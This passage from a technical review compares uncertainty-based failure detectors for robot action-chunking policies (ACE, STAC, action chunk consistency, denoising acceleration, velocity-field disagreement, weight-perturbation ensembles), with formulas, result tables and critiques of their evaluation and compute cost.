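| Stacking | 800 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 300 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Push Chair | 20 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.96 |
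| Average | | 0.92 / 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.78 |

ACE alone had a higher average than any of the four existing methods in the comparison, including STAC at 0.68. It caught 92% of failures, on average a quarter of the way through the maximum rollout length, but it also raised a false alarm in 44% of successful rollouts.

The novelty score raised the average by 0.04, but about four fifths of that gain comes from Push Chair, which has 20 rollouts. FIPER and ACE perform almost the same on the three simulated tasks, which have 1,500 rollouts in total.

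ACE's best window was 45 replanning steps, and one of FIPER's two windows was 50. Push-T rollouts last at most 38 replanning steps and Push Chair rollouts at most 22, so on these tasks both windows cover every step since the start of the rollout. The score is then a running total, which Römer and colleagues criticise in STAC because it responds to the length of a rollout. The time-varying threshold reduces this problem by comparing each total with calibration totals at the same step.

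An outside check shows how much rollout length can matter. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on the original rollouts and reproduced the results for ACE and FIPER to within 0.05 on all five tasks. They then replaced the score with a clock that only counts steps, calibrated the same way. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four tasks. On Push-T it reached 0.97 against FIPER's 0.71, because every failed rollout runs until time is up and most successes end sooner. On Stacking the clock scored 0.50, which is chance level, against FIPER's 0.73.

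However, a clock raises its alarms late. On timestep-wise accuracy, which rewards early alarms, it was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. Li and colleagues also checked whether FIPER had raised an alarm by a quarter of the maximum rollout length, counting only rollouts still running at that point. Its balanced accuracy was 0.55 on Sorting and 0.60 on Stacking, both above chance, but the novelty score alone did at least as well on these two tasks. In Push-T they found no signal above chance at any point they checked. FIPER therefore provides some information about failure early in a rollout, but much less than an average of 0.78 suggests, and it is not clear that this information comes from ACE.

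Detections also look early partly because of tuning. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type that gave the best timestep-wise accuracy on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose these settings on half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half, balanced accuracy hardly changed, but timestep-wise accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on Pretzel.

### Requiring both alarms or either one

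Römer and colleagues compared FIPER's rule with a version that raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. They tried three thresholds: the time-varying one, a constant, and a band around the average calibration curve, wide enough that the desired share of calibration rollouts stays inside from start to finish. These are averages over the five tasks:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Balanced accuracy | TPR | TNR | Detection time |
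|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Band | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Constant | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Both scores | Time-varying | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Either score | Band | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.18 | (0.08) |
| Either score | Constant | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Either score | Time-varying | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.05 | (0.02) |

Raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds was more accurate than raising one when either did, for every type of threshold. When both scores were required, the band and the time-varying threshold gave the same balanced accuracy but different errors. With the band, FIPER missed 28% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of successes. With the time-varying threshold, it missed 8% and wrongly flagged 35%, and its alarms came much earlier. Römer and colleagues suggest the either-score rule, preferably with the constant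 threshold, for situations where a missed failure could injure someone.

They conclude from the 92% catch rate that failures involve unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions at the same time. The false alarm rates make this less convincing. With the time-varying threshold, the either-score rule flagged 95% of successes, the both-scores rule flagged 35%, and ACE alone flagged 44%. If the settings were similar, the novelty score alone must have flagged about 86% of successes (95 + 35 − 44). Since the novelty score flags nearly every rollout, successful or not, its flags are weak evidence of what failures have in common. This high flag rate also explains why adding the novelty score changed so little in simulation.

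### Limits and cost

Römer and colleagues point out that ACE depends on how uniform the demonstrations are. If people performed a movement in many ways, the policy reproduces that variety, and even the successful calibration runs have high entropy. This raises the threshold, so entropy can stay below it even when the policy lacks relevant data. Variation in the demonstrations is called aleatoric uncertainty, and Römer and colleagues leave open how to separate it from the policy's lack of data.

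They also consider a balanced accuracy of 78% too low for some uses, such as an assembly line where false alarms are expensive. Suppose a robot there succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts. At FIPER's average rates, the monitor would catch four or five of the five failures and raise about 33 false alarms, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false. There should be fewer false alarms in familiar conditions, since at least half of these tests used altered scenes. More calibration rollouts might also help, as might the policy's training data, which FIPER does not use.

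ACE, like STAC, needs a full batch of chunks at every replanning step. Römer and colleagues describe the extra computation as small for their single-task policies, but they expect it to grow for robots with many joints. The slowdown is already substantial for large policies. *SAFE* reports that generating ten chunks instead of one makes π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a related model, 2.2 times slower, and it rejects such scores for real robots for this reason. *ReAP* (2026) tested FIPER on three real-robot tasks and found balanced accuracies from 0.51 to 0.80. FIPER's run time was 225 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

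## Scores that need only one action chunk per step

The robot executes one chunk at a time, so the other chunks that STAC and ACE sample are used only for monitoring. Generating them takes a lot of time when the policy is large. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this time for π0.5, the successor to π0, on an A100 graphics processor. Generating one chunk took 68 milliseconds, while generating 20 chunks and computing their entropy took 583 milliseconds. A 50 Hz robot that replans every 25 actions needs a new chunk every 500 milliseconds, so this monitor would be too slow.

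The slowdown depends on the model and the software. The factor here is 8.5, far above what *SAFE* found for π0 with half as many chunks. *VLA-FAIL* tests π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, and reports that STAC and ACE with 32 samples are too slow to run live.

The paper also argues that a slow monitor could cause some of the failures it is supposed to predict, because a robot that waits longer for its next chunk acts on an older observation and may drift into unfamiliar states. This is plausible but untested, since the researchers ran the slow methods on recorded rollouts, where a delay cannot affect the robot. Their comparisons therefore measure only accuracy and, if anything, make the slow methods look better than they would on a running robot.

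### Action chunk consistency

Action chunk consistency (ACC), the overlap score in *VLA-FAIL*, uses only chunks that the policy generates anyway. At each replanning step, the monitor compares the unexecuted tail of the last chunk with the start of the new one. It looks only at the predicted position of the end effector, so there are D = 3 coordinates:

$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\left(\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,\,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,\,d}\right|\right)$$

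The part in brackets is the average gap between the two plans along coordinate d. v_d is the difference between the largest and smallest positions in the new plan over the overlap, although the paper calls it a velocity. A minimum value for v_d keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the robot stands still.

Suppose the two plans differ by 1 centimetre on average along each coordinate. If the new plan moves the gripper 10 centimetres along two coordinates and 2.5 along the third, the ratios are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is their mean, 0.2. If the new plan moves the gripper only 2 centimetres along each coordinate, the same gap gives a score of 0.5. Dividing by the distance moved reflects the idea that a centimetre of disagreement matters more in slow, precise work.

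The monitor then smooths the score over time:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat{s}_t$$

If the smoothed score is steady at 0.2 and a single comparison gives 1.2, the score rises only to 0.3 and then falls back. If that comparison and every later one give 1.2, the score passes a threshold of 0.7 at the seventh. With R = 10, the robot executes 60 actions between the first large disagreement and the alarm.

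### Why single chunks need so much smoothing

STAC averages out the chance differences between chunks over many samples at one moment, while ACC does so over time. If successive comparisons were independent, a smoothing weight of 0.9 would reduce the noise as much as averaging 19 of them, but they are not quite independent because neighbouring comparisons share a chunk. The researchers found that good detection rates required strong smoothing, and that more smoothing generally made detection more accurate but later.

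Smoothing cannot replace everything that a batch provides. STAC-Single, which is STAC with one chunk on each side, shows why. Each chunk is perfectly similar to itself, so the first two terms of the MMD are always 1, and the distance becomes

$$D = 2 - 2k(x, y)$$

The formula no longer subtracts the normal variety among plans, so when a policy keeps splitting evenly between two routes, the smoothed score settles near 1, while full STAC stays near 0. *VLA-FAIL* describes ACC as a single-sample estimator of STAC with added normalization, but ACC has the same limitation, so its score combines sampling spread with changes of plan.

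However, ACC should avoid the harmless rise in STAC's score just after a fork, because ACC compares the new plan only with the one the robot was following.

### Results on real robots

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and X-VLA on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks. In Blocks, the robot stacks one small wooden block on another; in Cups, it puts any of five cups into a larger one. Most combinations of policy and task had about 80 rollouts, some of which used unfamiliar positions, colours or objects. Every rollout ran for its full time, and after a success the robot waited in its home position. Failed rollouts were therefore no longer than successful ones, unlike in some of the earlier tests, which that difference in length undermined.

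The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged rollouts that really failed, and recall is the true positive rate. The area summarizes precision over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score reaches 1. A score unrelated to failure gets an area about equal to the share of rollouts that failed, so the table includes that share:

| Policy | Task | Share that failed | ACE | STAC | ACC |
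|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Blocks | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| X-VLA | Drawer | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| X-VLA | Cups | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| X-VLA | Kitchen | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| X-VLA | Stack T | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| X-VLA | Mixer | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| π0.5 | Blocks | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| π0.5 | Drawer | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| π0.5 | Cups | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
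| π0.5 | Kitchen | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| π0.5 | Stack T | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| π0.5 | Mixer | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

ACC beat ACE in ten of the twelve rows and STAC in nine. But STAC's results were strangely inconsistent across the policies. It scored 0.84 on Blocks with π0.5 and 0.35 with X-VLA, and it did worse than chance on five of the six X-VLA tasks.

The paper's suggestion that ACC raises fewer false alarms when a policy chooses between modes can't explain these swings, because STAC did very well with X-VLA on Cups, the task with the most varied demonstrations. X-VLA predicts 30 actions and executes 10, which leaves an overlap (H − R) of 20, but the listed settings give an overlap of 20 only for Cups and 10 for the other five tasks. STAC worked wherever the listed overlap equals H − R, including all six π0.5 tasks, and failed wherever it does not. An error in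 aligning the old and new chunks could produce this pattern, though the paper does not discuss this.

The π0.5 rows are a safer basis for comparison. In those rows, ACC averages 0.83, STAC 0.78 and ACE 0.67. The difference between ACC and STAC is small given how few rollouts there are per task, but these averages are enough to show that one chunk per step can do about as well as 32.

A score with a high area can still miss most failures when used as an alarm. In a separate test, the researchers set constant thresholds at the 95% level from 20 successful rollouts, which means using the highest of the 20 scores. One success with an unusually high score can therefore make the threshold too high to catch many failures. On Mixer with π0.5, ACC had an area of 0.85 but caught only 17% of failures, with no false alarms. On Kitchen with the same policy, it caught 89% with a true negative rate of 93%.

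*VLA-FAIL* combines ACC with a feature detector, and running both adds very little time. The time per chunk rose from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5.

### Results in simulation and the effect of each ingredient

LIBERO-Plus provided more data, with about 2,400 rollouts in each of four task groups. With π0.5, ACC had an average area of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for ACE and 0.45 for STAC. With X-VLA, STAC was highest at 1.00, followed by ACC at 0.96 and ACE at 0.82.

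STAC's perfect area under the curve is doubtful because it is inconsistent with the threshold test on the long-horizon tasks. In that test, STAC caught 36% of X-VLA's failures with a precision of 0.85, and a score with that many false alarms at that threshold cannot have an area above about 0.96. With calibrated thresholds, ACC had a higher balanced accuracy than STAC in seven of the eight combinations of policy and task group.

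ACC did not always have the best detection time. With X-VLA, it scored 0.27 and ACE scored 0.20, where lower is better. The paper averages detection time over levels of precision and counts a missed failure as detected only at the end. ACE's advantage is plausible because it needs neither a previous chunk nor persistent disagreement.

Dividing by the range of motion helped most in simulation. It raised ACC's area from 0.75 to 0.96 for X-VLA on the long-horizon tasks. On the real robot, it added a few hundredths at most, and it lowered the area from 0.90 to 0.83 for X-VLA on Drawer. Setting the minimum range below 0.01 on the real robot caused a sharp drop, because the division then amplified noise while the robot was nearly still. The researchers chose this minimum and the smoothing weight using Cups and one of the simulated task groups, so the results on those tasks may be slightly optimistic.

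A shorter overlap made ACC less accurate, but it kept some ability to detect failures even with a single shared action.

### Other overlap scores from single chunks

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan et al., 2026) uses a similar score to send the robot back to an earlier safe position after a failure. Its main policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), replans at every time step and averages all the predictions it has made for each future moment. The score is the mean squared difference between the new chunk and this averaged plan. ACT always produces the same chunk for the same observation, so there is no sampling noise to smooth out.

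On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the score averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.95. It did equally well when the researchers gave ACT a flow-matching output, which does add sampling noise. Comparing against an average of several earlier plans probably helps here. The tests were small, with only a few failures per task, and did not include STAC or ACE.

The exception was towel folding, where the score caught only half of the failures with either version of the policy. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to cloth varying so much that successive plans disagree even when the task is going well.

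Their threshold is also very high, at the 99.9th percentile of scores from individual video frames. At the 95th percentile, average balanced accuracy fell to 0.51, about chance. They attribute the drop to harmless spikes in the score when the robot moves from one part of a task to the next. Setting the threshold from individual frames makes this worse. A 30-second rollout at 30 Hz has 900 frames, so about 45 of them should exceed the 95th percentile even in an ordinary success. Calibrating on the peak score of each rollout avoids this problem.

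*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a smoothed distance between single chunks as a provisional label for training another detector. It adds the size of the actions to the label because a frozen robot can keep producing consistent plans.

### Denoising acceleration

A flow-matching policy computes about ten velocities on the way from noise to a finished chunk and normally discards them. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, use these velocities to estimate uncertainty without comparing any chunks. Their score, denoising acceleration, measures how much the velocity changes along the path:

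$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{k=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_k - v_{k-1}\rVert}{\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Here v_k is the velocity at step k, and p is the number of steps included. Dividing by the total speed makes the score independent of scale. If four velocities all have length 1 and point the same way, the score is 0. If the path turns once by 53 degrees, for example from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the change in velocity has length 0.89 and the score is 0.89.

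The reasoning starts from what an ideal velocity field does. At every point on the path, the velocity aims at the average of all the finished chunks that could still result:

$$v(A^{\tau}, \tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^{1} \mid A^{\tau}] - A^{\tau}}{1-\tau}$$

If only one chunk is possible, this target never moves, and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If the tool can go left or right, the target starts roughly midway between the two routes and shifts towards one of them as the noise disappears, so the path must bend or change speed.

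Rao and colleagues prove that when the spread is small, the expected score grows in proportion to the variance of the possible chunks. The result holds on average over starting noise, and it excludes the end of the path, where small changes in the target have a much larger effect on the velocity. A single path can also miss uncertainty in directions it does not travel.

The score estimates sampling spread with little compute. But because it is linked to variance, to a first approximation it cannot distinguish two precise routes from a loose scatter with the same variance, so a harmless choice between routes can raise it. In a simulated obstacle course, for example, the score was high exactly where the policy had several good ways round.

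Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the score ranked observations in roughly the same order as the largest distance between resampled chunks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To detect failures, the monitor keeps a running total of the score minus its normal level and a margin, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. At a target false alarm rate of 10%, denoising acceleration caught 69% of failures on average over nine settings. ACE caught 58% and STAC 57%, each with 32 samples in simulation and 16 on the real robot.

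Much of the lead over STAC comes from two settings. In one, π0.5 executed each chunk to the end, so STAC had no overlap to compare and caught 6% of failures, while denoising acceleration caught 49%. In the other, a real two-armed robot sorted medical supplies, and STAC caught 38% while denoising acceleration caught 94%. The two scores each averaged 68% across the remaining seven settings, but denoising acceleration still has the advantage there because it needs no network evaluations beyond those that produce the chunk.

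These simulated tests also have the recurring problem that failures run longer than successes. With π0.5 on LIBERO, successes lasted 15.5 chunks on average, while failures ran to the limit of 28, 30 or 52 chunks. The real-robot calibration used eight successes, but guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 10% requires nine.

The velocities can also show which part of the robot is uncertain. When an operator covered the camera on the left wrist, the score for the left arm's actions rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095. An alarm based only on the left arm's score went off 1.2 seconds later, while one based on the right arm's score took 16.5 seconds.

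A score from a single chunk can still be slow to compute. Ben-Ami and colleagues estimate how strongly nearby paths would converge on the same result, which requires derivatives of the velocity field and takes 204 milliseconds, three times as long as the plain policy. However, their score is less affected by harmless choices. When π0.5 had to put two pots on a stove and could start with either, the entropy of 20 samples rose substantially, while their score rose only modestly. They use the score to decide when to replan and have not tested it as a failure alarm.

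### Policies that make new plans agree with old ones

Overlap scores assume that the policy can change its planned actions from one chunk to the next. Several methods now limit these changes to make movements smoother. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced real-time chunking, in which the policy computes its next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The new chunk must begin with the old actions that the robot will have executed by the time the chunk is ready. The method then fills in the remaining actions to fit with these, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

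Real-time chunking should lower ACC and STAC by construction, because the old plan becomes an input to the new one. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a robot model that uses this method, predicts 32 actions and starts a new prediction every five steps, so consecutive predictions overlap by 27 actions. Its guidance has full strength on the first five of these steps and on those that pass during the computation. If the computation takes three steps and the guidance works perfectly, eight of the 27 shared actions agree whatever the camera shows. Guidance then fades gradually, so it also pulls many of the remaining shared actions closer to the old plan.

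*SEAM* has a milder version. After each sampling step, it moves the first 20 shared actions slightly towards the old plan, and at its standard strength the last correction removes 20% of the remaining gap. In its tests with π0.5 on ten simulated tasks, real-time chunking cut the average jump between the last action of one chunk and the first of the next by 48%, but the success rate rose only from 94.8% to 95.1%. In one example, real-time chunking made the robot continue with a grasp that had already failed, and an overlap score could stay low throughout such a failure.

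There appears to be no published test of how these methods affect failure detection. Recalibrating would lower the threshold along with the scores, so detection would suffer only if failed runs lost more of their disagreement than successful ones did. An engineer could avoid the problem by generating a second chunk without guidance and comparing it with the old plan, though this takes more computation. It would not help with Yang, Shi and colleagues' *ChunkFlow* (2026), which trains the policy itself to make overlapping predictions agree. Even its unguided chunks should therefore show less of the disagreement that ACC and STAC measure.

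## Measuring disagreement between models instead of between samples

All the disagreement scores so far compare outputs of a single trained network, so they reflect only what that network has learned. If people demonstrated two routes, the samples will split between them no matter how well the policy has learned the task. If the network has learned one wrong movement, the samples will agree on it. Römer and colleagues left open how to separate variety in the demonstrations from a lack of relevant data. Agia and colleagues note that the variance of one policy's samples does not measure the model's own uncertainty. Measuring that uncertainty would take several trained policies, which they ruled out because of the computation required.

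### Splitting the total entropy

Suppose that N different models all fit the training data well. For the current observation, model i gives a distribution p_i over action chunks, and p̄ is the average of the N distributions. The entropy E of that average splits exactly into two parts:

$$E(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first sum is the aleatoric part, the average variety within each model. It reflects variation in the demonstrations, and collecting more of the same demonstrations would not reduce it. The second sum is the epistemic part. It measures how far each model departs from the average, and it shrinks when new data bring the models together. (The full Bayesian version averages over all network weights that the data leave plausible. Nobody can compute that for a large network, so a few trained models stand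 in for it.)

The table applies this to two models at the fork in Push-T:

| Model 1 goes left | Model 2 goes left | Total entropy | Within the models | Between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each model is certain, but they choose opposite sides. A monitor that samples from either one measures no spread, because every sample takes the same side. When both models split evenly, the same monitor measures the largest possible spread, although the models agree completely. Measures of sampling spread, including ACE, estimate only the uncertainty within one model.

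This division is less clear in trained networks. When Rao and colleagues gave π0.5 unfamiliar inputs, its sampled action chunks varied widely. A lack of data can therefore increase the spread among samples too, but nothing in the training ensures that it will.

### Why one action per model is not enough

Disagreement can instead be measured by training several policies and computing the variance of their proposed actions. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) argue in *Diff-DAgger* that this variance can also be high when several actions are valid, even if the policies are not uncertain. In their example, a robot can travel either way round a circle. Where the paths divide, every policy has learned both directions and picks one at random, so the proposed actions differ by chance.

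Lee and colleagues show the effect on a simulated version of the T-pushing task. One expert demonstrator turned the block clockwise and another turned it anticlockwise. An ensemble of five diffusion policies trained on both experts' demonstrations caught only 29% of the failures. Lee and colleagues think the opposing demonstrations made the variance high even on the training data, which raised the threshold. When the demonstrations came from a single expert, the ensemble caught every failure but also flagged 89% of the successes.

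A useful score therefore has to compare the models' whole distributions. The KL divergence does this, but computing it exactly is too slow for these policies.

### Velocity-field disagreement

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* avoids this problem with velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares the velocities that two models compute while turning noise into a finished chunk. As before, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished chunk).

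Both models start from the same noise distribution, so at τ = 0 the divergence between them is 0. From there it grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(v_1 - v_2)\cdot(\nabla\log p_1^{\tau} - \nabla\log p_2^{\tau})\right]$$

where p₁^τ and p₂^τ are the two models' distributions of half-noisy chunks. For the mixture of noise and data that flow matching uses, the velocity determines each gradient:

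$$\nabla\log p^{\tau}(A) = \frac{\tau\,v(A) - A}{1-\tau}$$

The difference between the gradients is therefore τ/(1 − τ) times the difference between the velocities. Substituting this and adding up the growth from 0 to 1 gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_1(A^{\tau}, O) - v_2(A^{\tau}, O)\rVert^2\right] d\tau$$

The average is taken over half-noisy chunks from the first model. (The paper writes s for τ, so its weight is s/(1 − s).) The identity is exact for ideal velocity fields and approximate for trained networks. The average divergence over all pairs of models is an upper bound on the epistemic part of the entropy, but can be a loose one. In the 90/10 example above, averaging over all four pairs, including each model with itself, gives 1.27 bits, while the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. The looseness matters little for an alarm,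 because calibration sets the threshold on the same scale as the score.

The weight is 0.11 at τ = 0.1, 1 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9, so disagreements at late steps count most. If each model is certain of a single chunk and the two chunks are a distance d apart, the models' velocities differ by d/(1 − τ). With ten equal steps starting at τ = 0, the last step then contributes 86% of the total. Consistent with this, leaving out late steps in the experiments hurt detection more than leaving out early ones.

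If two models have the same distribution, their ideal velocity fields are identical too, so a fork that both have learned adds nothing to the score. In the failure tests, VFD works as follows:

1. The acting policy generates B = 8 chunks and stores the half-noisy versions at τ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, along with its own velocities there.
2. The second model computes its velocities at exactly the same half-noisy chunks. It never generates chunks of its own.
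3. The monitor weights the squared differences and averages them over the chunks:

$$s_{\text{VFD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\tau}\; 0.2\,\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\lVert v_1(A_b^{\tau}, O) - v_2(A_b^{\tau}, O)\rVert^2$$

The factor 0.2 is the spacing between the four values of τ. With more than two models, the monitor averages the result over the other models.

This version measures disagreement in only one direction, from the acting policy to the other model. It is large when the policy plans actions that the other model would rarely produce, and fairly small when the only difference is that the other model also produces a route that the policy doesn't. This seems right for a monitor.

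For the large policies, both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint and are fine-tuned on the same data, shuffled differently for each model.

### Whether VFD tracks what the policy has learned

Before testing alarms, the researchers checked whether the score was higher on tasks where the policy failed more often. They computed it on the opening observations of ten long LIBERO tasks and compared each task's average score with its success rate. The table gives rank correlations between score and failure, where 1 means the score ranked the tasks in exact order of failure rate. SmolVLA is a VLA with 0.55 billion parameters, and FastWAM is a 6-billion-parameter policy built on a video model.

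| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, from one model | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Distance between two models' chunks, independent noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Variance between two models' chunks, same noise | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The order of the rows supports the theory. Sampling spread did worst, and with FastWAM it tended to be lower on the harder tasks. Comparing two models helped, especially when both started from the same noise, which removes some of the chance differences. VFD did best with all three policies. However, there were only ten tasks, and a score for the opening scene cannot show problems that develop later.

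### Failure-detection tests

The alarm tests used Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and a real robot arm. The Push-T policy learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of 200 rollouts, all under familiar conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, SmolVLA succeeded in 49% of 1,800 rollouts with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or layout. SmolVLA also controlled the real arm, which had to place a bowl on a plate, stack bowls or put a Lego brick in a drawer. The researchers added unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan to the background, and the arm succeeded in 85 of 152 rollouts.

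Each threshold came from the peak scores of 20 successful rollouts per task, or 10 on the real robot, at the 90% level. Besides STAC and ACE, the comparison included two novelty scores trained on the policy's own data. One uses random network distillation, as in FIPER. The other, logpZO, trains a flow-matching model on features of the observation and measures how unlikely the current features are. The table shows balanced accuracy, with VFD's detection rates in the last column:

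| Test | STAC | ACE | Distillation | logpZO | VFD | VFD: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.89 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| Real robot | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

VFD's average is 8 percentage points above that of logpZO, the best existing method. Its main advantage over the novelty scores is fewer false alarms. On the real robot, logpZO flagged 51% of successes and the distillation score flagged 60%, while VFD flagged 13%. An unfamiliar pan in the background makes the scene new, but the two models can still agree on how to move the bowl.

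VFD's lead did not hold in every test. ACE scored slightly higher under changed camera angles (0.73 against 0.72), and logpZO scored clearly higher on the real drawer task (0.71 against 0.60). VFD also raises its alarms late, about halfway through the longest rollout on the real robot. On timestep-wise accuracy, which rewards early alarms, VFD averaged 0.60 and logpZO averaged 0.59.

Every method in this comparison raised an alarm as soon as the score for a single step passed the threshold, whereas STAC was designed to use a running total and ACE a sliding window. This reduces the influence of rollout length, which distorted several earlier tests, but it may also have weakened the STAC and ACE scores.

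### What a second model costs

On the real robot's graphics processor, SmolVLA needs 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk. The researchers measured how much time VFD adds at several settings:

| Comparison | Values of τ | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two models | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two models | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
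| Two models | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One model and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Most of the added time in the faster versions is fixed. The second model must itself process the images and the instruction, which takes about 25 milliseconds, before it can compute any velocities. With a single chunk and a single value of τ, monitoring makes the policy only 1.19 times slower and loses three points of accuracy.

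Measuring disagreement between models also requires training a second model. Fine-tuning SmolVLA for 4,000 steps took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so repeating the initial 30,000-step fine-tuning to make a second copy would take roughly four hours at that rate. The second copy also doubles the memory needed for the weights. Training time and memory use would both be higher for π0.5, which is several times larger.

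### Changing the weights of one model

The noisy copy in the last row of the table avoids the extra training. The researchers made it by adding small random numbers to the policy's weights, and it did almost as well as a separately trained model at the same settings. They tried dozens of combinations of noise strengths, and a range of them, not just one, gave balanced accuracies between 0.66 and 0.68. Adding noise only to the part that generates actions gave at most 0.62, so the useful disagreement seems to come mainly from how the model processes the images and the instruction.

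Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build their whole method, PFD, on such copies. For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, a changed copy is

$$W' = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A B^{\top}$$

A and B are matrices of random numbers with only r = 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength of the change. The product AB^⊤ has low rank, so it takes little memory to store. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, A and B together contain about 262,000 numbers, while an unrestricted change would need 4.2 million.

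The monitor keeps the original policy and four changed copies of it, all fixed during a rollout. Each generates an action chunk from the same starting noise. The score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over the actions in the chunk and over the last five replanning steps. Only the original policy controls the robot.

Lee and Har justify this with a split of the variance that parallels the split of the entropy:

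$$\text{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\text{Var}(a \mid \theta)\right] + \text{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid \theta]\right)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the second term is the epistemic part. Their score is only loosely related to it. The theory requires weights that are plausible given the training data, and the predictions from such weights differ only where the data do not settle them. The score uses random changes in every direction, so it measures how sensitive the policy is to damage to its weights. That sensitivity should be higher where training has constrained the policy less, but it is not the same as epistemic uncertainty. Forks can still raise the score, because a slight change in the weights may turn the same starting noise into an action that passes an obstacle on the other side.

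The tests on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects, altered scenes and changed object appearances, allow an unusually clean comparison. A baseline called Sampling uses the same variance formula and the same number of chunks, but it varies the starting noise and leaves the weights alone. The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Chance level is 0.5. These are averages over 6,000 rollouts of π0.5 in 12 groups:

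| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of internal features | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 |
| Sampling | 0.814 | 0.712 |
| ACE | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| PFD | 0.866 | 0.760 |

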